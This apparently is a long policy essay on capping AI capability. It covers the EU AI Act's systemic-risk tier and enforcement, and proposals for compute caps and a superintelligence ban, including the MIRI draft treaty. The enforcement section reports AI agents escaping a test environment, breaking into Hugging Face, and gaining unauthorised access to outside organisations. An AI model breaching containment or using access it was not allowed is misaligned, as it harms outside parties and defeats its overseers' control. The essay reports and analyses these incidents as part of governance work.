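France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023. In a joint paper they proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions, and argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They also had an industrial interest, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing such models and lobbied against the rules.

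The three governments' argument holds for many harms. A biased hiring tool does harm when firms use it to recruit, and those firms can test for the bias. But a small company that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model can hardly find out whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and it usually can't remove that ability. The model's developer is in a much better position to do both.

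The negotiators reached a compromise that December. The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market its "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy, but only providers of the most capable models must manage "systemic risk". The European Parliament now describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

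### High-impact capabilities

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*).

This standard rises as AI improves, but the level of capability that is dangerous may stay the same. A model that can help a novice make a virus in 2026 will be about as dangerous in 2028, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. If so, on a strict reading of the recital, it would no longer have high-impact capabilities. A law that aimed to keep AI below a dangerous level would define that level by what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models.

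The Act also has a fixed number. If the compute used to train a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. (A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can in theory do more than twice as many, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data.) Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and need

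10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same estimate from the Austrian regulator. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained with less than that.

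By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, which outscore it, were trained with less. But a model below that threshold can still be in the upper tier because of its capabilities or because the Commission puts it there.

### Entering and leaving the tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers can calculate compute in advance, so the notice may be due before the training run ends. The provider doesn't need permission for the run.

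With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a provider whose 10²⁵ FLOP training run went badly might show that the resulting model was mediocre. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if its evidence is too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

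The Commission can also designate a model for the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, compute, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A popular model of moderate ability could therefore end up in the tier, because the criteria depend partly on use. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

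### Duties above the threshold

Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. None of these duties limits how capable a model may be, and a provider that fulfils them can exceed the threshold by any margin.

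The duty to mitigate could become a limit on capabilities if no mitigation were good enough. Article 55 doesn't define how much risk may remain. To decide that, most providers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but according to *Article 55*, a commentary on that provision, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

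The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models in the upper tier. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although it may add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards it will use at each tier and leaves a margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

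Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company must reduce the risk before it proceeds with the model's development, release or use. It may have to withhold or withdraw the model, restrict access or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, and its next model reaches that tier. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, blocks dangerous answers and gives only vetted biologists access to the full version. It may release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but has to hold the model back if it finds no safeguards that make the risk acceptable. The limit therefore depends on whether safeguards can make the risk acceptable. Because it covers development as well as release, it can in principle stop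 training.

The weakness is that the company chooses the tier, runs or commissions the tests and makes the judgement. A company willing to take large risks can write a framework that accepts them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the framework and can challenge it, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

The Code tries to prevent careless decisions inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must encourage a "reasoned and balanced" approach to risk. The study compares these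 measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The measures make it harder to overlook a risk, but the company still has an interest in accepting it.

### Who signed

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, Mistral therefore accepted a version of what it had lobbied against in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

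Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Code arguably does go beyond the Act on one point, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but doesn't expressly require them to stop development when a risk is unacceptable. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to find its own way of showing that it does.

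### A ban that depends on safeguards

Article 5 now contains a conditional limit too, and this one is binding. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that "capability alone does not engage the prohibition". A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce the prohibited material. It also breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards against such output and the system's design, training or capabilities make that output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Adequate safeguards may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

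A provider can therefore comply by removing the ability or by restricting its use. The choice matters most for open-weight image generators, because users can switch off a filter like the one in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Doing so would hardly count as a significant technical modification, so the provider may have to clean the training data or keep the model off the market.

The ability is narrow and has almost no legitimate use. Lawmakers would find it much harder to write the same rule for biology or computer security, where abilities have many legitimate uses.

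### The power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest power over a model. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

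The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with its requests. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, 3 per cent is 1.5 billion. The maximum for a practice banned under Article 5 is 7 per cent, so the Act allows a larger fine for a forbidden use than for a failure to control the most capable models.

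Article 93 covers a model's presence on the EU market. It has no provision on training, and a company that withdrew a model in Europe could keep selling it in the United States and training its successor. Losing European customers might discourage a company from building a model it couldn't sell there, but Article 93 doesn't prohibit building it. No one can effectively recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

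The Commission has one indirect way to restrict training. It can make commitments to reduce a systemic risk binding, but only if the provider offers them. For example, if a provider offered to delay a larger training run until it had better safeguards, the Commission could hold it to that.

### Models that nobody has released

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Both the definition of a general-purpose model and the rules on the Act's scope exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

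This seems to conflict with Article 55, which covers risks from development. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as holding a provider responsible, once a model is on the market, for how it developed the model, including risks it could have reduced earlier. On that reading, a model that never reaches the market would create no duty, however capable it was.

The Act would probably cover a company that used a very capable model only for its own staff in Paris. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts the system into service has generally placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

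The Act might not cover the same use in San Francisco, because it defines putting a system into service as supplying or using it in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that a California laboratory used only to design its next model could still fall outside the rules, and this use worries many people who want a capability limit.

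### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice. It can use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55. Arab48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

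By then the AI Office had a harder case, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

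Luca Bertuzzi reported on 14 October in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. In late November, the European Commission confirmed its requests for information in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

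The agents were being tested, so the companies may argue that the research exemption applies. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The Commission has good reason to want this reading, since otherwise a model could do serious damage in Europe without the Act applying to it. But placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to others as part of a business, and nobody supplies a model that escapes. The Commission's case would be stronger if the company was already selling the model when the incident happened, because the duties of Article 55 would then clearly apply.

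Even if the Commission's reading succeeds, the law would apply only after a model had escaped. Under a conditional limit on development, the company would have to judge before the test whether it could contain the model. The Code calls for signatories to make that judgement, which may be why the Commission's questions cover their risk assessments as well as the incidents.

Up to early December 2026, the only enforcement the Commission had made public was requests for information. It also had few staff to do more. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. That was about one for each company that received a request that August.

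### Disputes over the number and the evidence

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission issued guidelines in July 2025, partly in response to companies' more general complaints about the Act's burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

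The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The Omnibus left the figure unchanged in July. It also didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

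Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B from the presumption. That fits the Act's definition, since neither is now among the most advanced models. But the Commission would still have to use testing to find efficient models that are already below the current threshold. A higher threshold therefore saves work only if the AI Office trusts that models below it are harmless.

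Critics who want stricter enforcement say the AI Office depends too much on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has also called enforcement inadequate (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

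The demand for checks seems justified whatever one thinks of the threshold. Companies have a reason to undercount their compute if they want to avoid the upper tier's duties, and to test leniently if they want to release a model. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, which may reveal an ability that the company missed or played down. But a finished model is poor evidence of how much compute was used to train it, so checking the 10²⁵ figure requires data centre records.

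## Proposals for a fixed ceiling: compute caps and a ban on superintelligence

The EU places extra duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but it still allows them to train larger models. Some people want governments to set a fixed limit, either by capping training compute or by banning superintelligence. They agree that AI beyond some level is too dangerous to build now, but their proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand.

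### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*Time*, 2023), he wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips used to train AI, put a ceiling on training compute, and lower it as methods improved. He gave no figure for the ceiling.

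Other proposals specify compute thresholds or a time period. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a moratorium threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower "danger" threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. The staff of ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Individual countries would first create laws and institutions to prevent AI that people can't control, and international institutions would follow.

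Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits on compute in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its appendices set the limits at 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. He wants to hold general capability at about the human level.

Aaron Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team made the most detailed proposal in November 2025. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The version they presented at a 2026 conference has the same thresholds.

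The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It consists of one sentence calling for a prohibition and a paragraph of context, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It contains no compute figure. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number at over 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one in the 2023 letter.

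| Proposal | What it would limit | Level | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Training compute and large chip clusters | No figure, but falling over time | All governments |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people can't control | Superintelligence, for 20 years | National governments, then international institutions |
| Aguirre | Training compute and running speed | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | The United States first, then other countries |
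| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, chips and research | 10²⁴ FLOP | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified |

By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, Aguirre's cap would have allowed both GPT-4 and Grok 4, while Scher and colleagues' cap would have allowed neither. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Because nobody knows how much training that would take, they would rather set the cap too low than too high.

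The proposals are not independent. Yudkowsky and Scher's team both belong to MIRI, and Aguirre runs the organisation behind the Statement. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its first article is nearly the same as the first article in Scher and colleagues' draft.

Yudkowsky set no date or test for lifting his moratorium. The Statement sets two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (giving AI the goals that people intend), that experts would have to agree the methods work, and that governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development would resume in a single project under global monitoring. They think this could take decades.

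These conditions differ from those in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a company proceed once its own safeguards make the risk acceptable. Under a ban on superintelligence, even a company with excellent safeguards would have to wait for everyone else to agree. This requirement makes sense if companies judge their own safeguards poorly, which is the best argument for a fixed ceiling.

### How a draft treaty would work

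Scher and colleagues modelled their agreement on treaties about nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, with a technical body under it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The council would therefore have to bring other countries into the agreement or prevent them from catching up.

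Developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the compute before they start. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

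By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these rules, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move each cluster to a declared facility, unless it was already in a suitable one, and register its location, type and size. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them and could scrap them only under supervision.

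Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. A monthly visit could easily miss a prohibited run that short, so large data centres would need continuous monitoring.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make the most advanced ones. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Normally, only members of the agreement could buy AI chips, which would give other countries a reason to join.

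Inspectors in the data centre would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. They could measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operators' declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could also insist on slow cables between chips. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

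A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request a "challenge inspection". The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council would decide by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues also expect both countries to gather their own intelligence, and their proposal includes asylum for whistleblowers. A veto would raise suspicion, but the other country would still lack the assurance that the agreement is meant to provide.

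If one country accused another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country that did so would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Any country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters.

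### What exists already

Governments have some of the tools to enforce a compute cap. The United States restricts exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them. Intelligence agencies can find the largest data centres in satellite pictures, because 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 cameras, so continuous international inspection is possible, though nobody has tried it on data centres at this scale. The EU's duty to notify gives regulators some information about the largest training runs.

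No international body keeps a register of AI chips or has the right to inspect the data centres that house them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and these would be hard to find. They think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft requires governments to register every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days, but a table in their appendix schedules the registration of clusters that small for the second year.

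Chips could do part of the inspectors' work. *Keep the Future Human* lists features that engineers could build in, such as a way to confirm a chip's location, a list of the other chips it may connect to, and a licence for a fixed amount of training or inference. Aguirre says that everything he proposes is technologically possible today, but Scher and colleagues expect that features able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to install. Until then, they would rely on people at the site.

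Another practical difficulty is that developers can reach 10²⁴ FLOP without owning a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, enough for a run of about that size, for up to tens of millions of dollars. But cloud companies know who their customers are, so a government could start by requiring them to report large rentals.

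The main thing missing is political will. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore also describe a gradual route that starts with hotlines, joint declarations and shared information about data centres, and introduces a cap only later.

### How a compute cap erodes

Even with perfect enforcement, a fixed compute cap becomes less strict every year. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises g-fold a year, so that each year developers need only 1/g as much compute to reach the same level of ability. After t years, a cap of C allows as much ability as

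C × gᵗ

allows today. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is worth 2.7 × 10²⁶ after three years. If g is 6, it is worth 2.2 × 10²⁷.

Scher and colleagues take g to be about 3, based on past trends. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with about a seventh of the compute. This suggests a saving of about threefold a year, and the true rate was presumably higher because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and a developer can also save compute by training on the outputs of someone else's model.

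Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress in one step. Uncertainty about g also compounds. The difference between g = 3 and g = 6 grows to a factor of 8 after three years and about 1,000 after ten, so nobody can write a reliable schedule for a cap many years in advance.

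Governments could lower the cap over time, as Yudkowsky proposed. To cancel a threefold gain each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years and to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in 18 minutes, so the law would by then have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

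Lowering the cap could also be politically difficult. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a permanent reduction. The same rule protects the cap against pressure to raise it, but the cap will still become less effective over time if it isn't lowered.

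For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could escape notice, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

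A compute cap might slow efficiency research even without banning it, because researchers could no longer test whether new methods work in very large models. But developers who couldn't make models more capable by buying more chips would have a stronger reason to look for better methods, and much of that work needs only small models. It is uncertain which effect would be larger.

A compute cap can still slow AI development even as efficiency gains erode it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined increase over three years is about 2,500-fold. With compute capped at the level of today's largest runs, the increase is 27-fold. A cap that nobody lowers therefore works more like a pace limit than a fixed ceiling, which may satisfy people who only want to slow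 AI down.

A compute cap wouldn't be enough for people who want to rule out superintelligence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make compute about 10¹² times as effective. If effectiveness tripled every year, that would take 25 years. The paper also estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, which is the same as Scher and colleagues' cap. The comparison is rough because this figure ignores the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. But it suggests that no law of nature prevents someone from building human-level AI under the cap.

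### Compute as a measure of danger

A cap on training compute also applies regardless of what a model does. A small model that designs toxins, as MegaSyn did, may be more dangerous than a large one that predicts the weather. Undoing the filter on Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took only about 1/400 of the compute at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft, so a compute cap would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of misuse.

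Scher and colleagues agree that limiting capability directly would be better, but they use compute because they want a limit that applies before a dangerous model exists. Their exceptions for safe applications would reduce the burden on harmless projects, and the technical body would test models between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether the thresholds should change. These arguments are a good defence of compute as a limit on general-purpose AI, but they don't show that models below the cap are safe.

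Compute is also hard to count. A developer could train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and report only the small model's training. The rules in *Keep the Future Human* would count all the computation that affected a model, including the compute of any other model that generated some of its training data, unless a person has significantly changed the data in between. This would close the loophole in principle, but developers take much of their data from the web, where they often can't tell which texts a model wrote, so an accurate total may be impossible.

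Models can also become more capable after training. A model that reasons longer before answering, or tries many answers and chooses the best, can do better than one would expect from its training compute. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that large training runs may matter less. They also note that a new way of prompting might make an old model much better at an important task. Their draft mainly restricts training, and they warn that if companies build a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will need much more intrusive controls.

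Aguirre's cap on running speed is meant to address this problem, but it is very high. It would allow a model 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about what 100,000 H100s provide at full standard speed. The cap would stop a system from thinking enormously faster than people do. It doesn't limit how long a slower system may work on a problem, so a slower system might still reach the same answer later.

### Where superintelligence begins

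The Statement avoids these difficulties by not mentioning compute, but it gives inspectors no test to apply. "All humans" and "essentially all cognitive tasks" are very demanding criteria. An AI that surpassed everyone at hacking, biology and persuasion but was poor at some unrelated tasks might not count as superintelligence, even though it could be extremely dangerous. Bloomberg's description of superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans" is even vaguer.

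Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets this definition, and an inspector who waited until one did would act only after it had been built. Their draft agreement therefore uses the definition to state its purpose and relies on the compute cap for enforcement. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence.

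The signatories could reasonably reply that a short statement is not a law, and that legislators often begin with a purpose and define the details later. Support for the Statement is still weak evidence of support for any particular cap, because people who agree that nobody should build superintelligence may disagree completely about a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would forbid models that companies already sell.

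### The power of the enforcer

Whoever enforces a global cap would have considerable power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could stop a training run anywhere in the coalition, decide which research is legal, and inspect data centres that hold private information. Other countries would face sanctions or even military strikes under rules they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be so broad that it covers harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A government could abuse a broad definition to control software it disliked.

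They accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. If a company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, they argue, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious point if superintelligence is near and obedient. If AI levels off well below superintelligence, the world would have accepted the inspectors' powers unnecessarily.

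If one government could switch off every advanced chip, it could threaten any country or company that depended on them. Scher and colleagues mention that new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, which would make it harder for one government to abuse that power. But each of those countries could then threaten to withhold its approval.

### Force and deterrence

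The most controversial part of Yudkowsky's article was about enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said these actions would inevitably cause a wider war.

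"Inevitably" is too strong. One commenter on the forum post that quoted Yudkowsky's article pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack led to war. Another replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, would be far more dangerous.

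Whether the threat of force is worth its risk depends on how much it would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that the threat adds one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war, and that nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as human extinction. The threat is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. No one can measure these probabilities. Someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but someone who thinks that most uncontrolled AI projects would fail harmlessly may not.

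Scher and colleagues would try diplomacy and sanctions first and have the council review every use of force. They assume that the United States and China have joined because they fear superintelligence. If so, most of the likely targets would be weaker countries or private groups. The agreement is most dangerous if one of the two leading members cheats, since the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the prohibited project continue.

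Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is an alternative that does not require a treaty. Its supporters argue that states can already sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres, so a government that expects sabotage has little reason to make a reckless bid for superintelligence. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups and to continue competing economically and militarily. Deterrence would create an informal ceiling at the level of capability that alarms a rival enough to attack.

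MAIM has the advantage that governments don't have to agree on anything. But each would have to guess what its rivals were building and how much they would tolerate, and a mistaken guess could start a war. A treaty with inspectors gives governments better information and a chance to explain themselves before anyone attacks. The MIRI draft also relies on the threat of sabotage, however, so it differs from MAIM mainly in having agreed rules for deterrence.

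### Public opinion

Under the Statement, the prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in, so opinion polls could affect both whether it began and when it ended. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of American adults on 19 October 2025, three days before the Statement. According to the institute's summary, three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight like that of medicines rather than industry self-regulation. In results quoted in *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum discussion started by plex (2025), 64 per cent felt that "superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven" safe, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

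The sponsor campaigns for a ban, and the wording probably helped its side. Few people will say they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown it to be safe, and "fast, unregulated" makes the alternative sound reckless. A question that mentioned delays to new medicines, or the chance of China going ahead alone, might have produced a different result. But 64 to 5 is a large gap, and different wording would probably not reverse it.

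The results show wide support for caution about superhuman AI, but they don't show support for any of the measures that would enforce it. A respondent could want proof of safety and still oppose Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The poll also covered only Americans, while the ban would apply to everyone. Showing that a solid majority of the world's population agrees, which is Häggström's condition, would require much broader evidence.

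## Company thresholds: limits that depend on safeguards, 2023 to 2026

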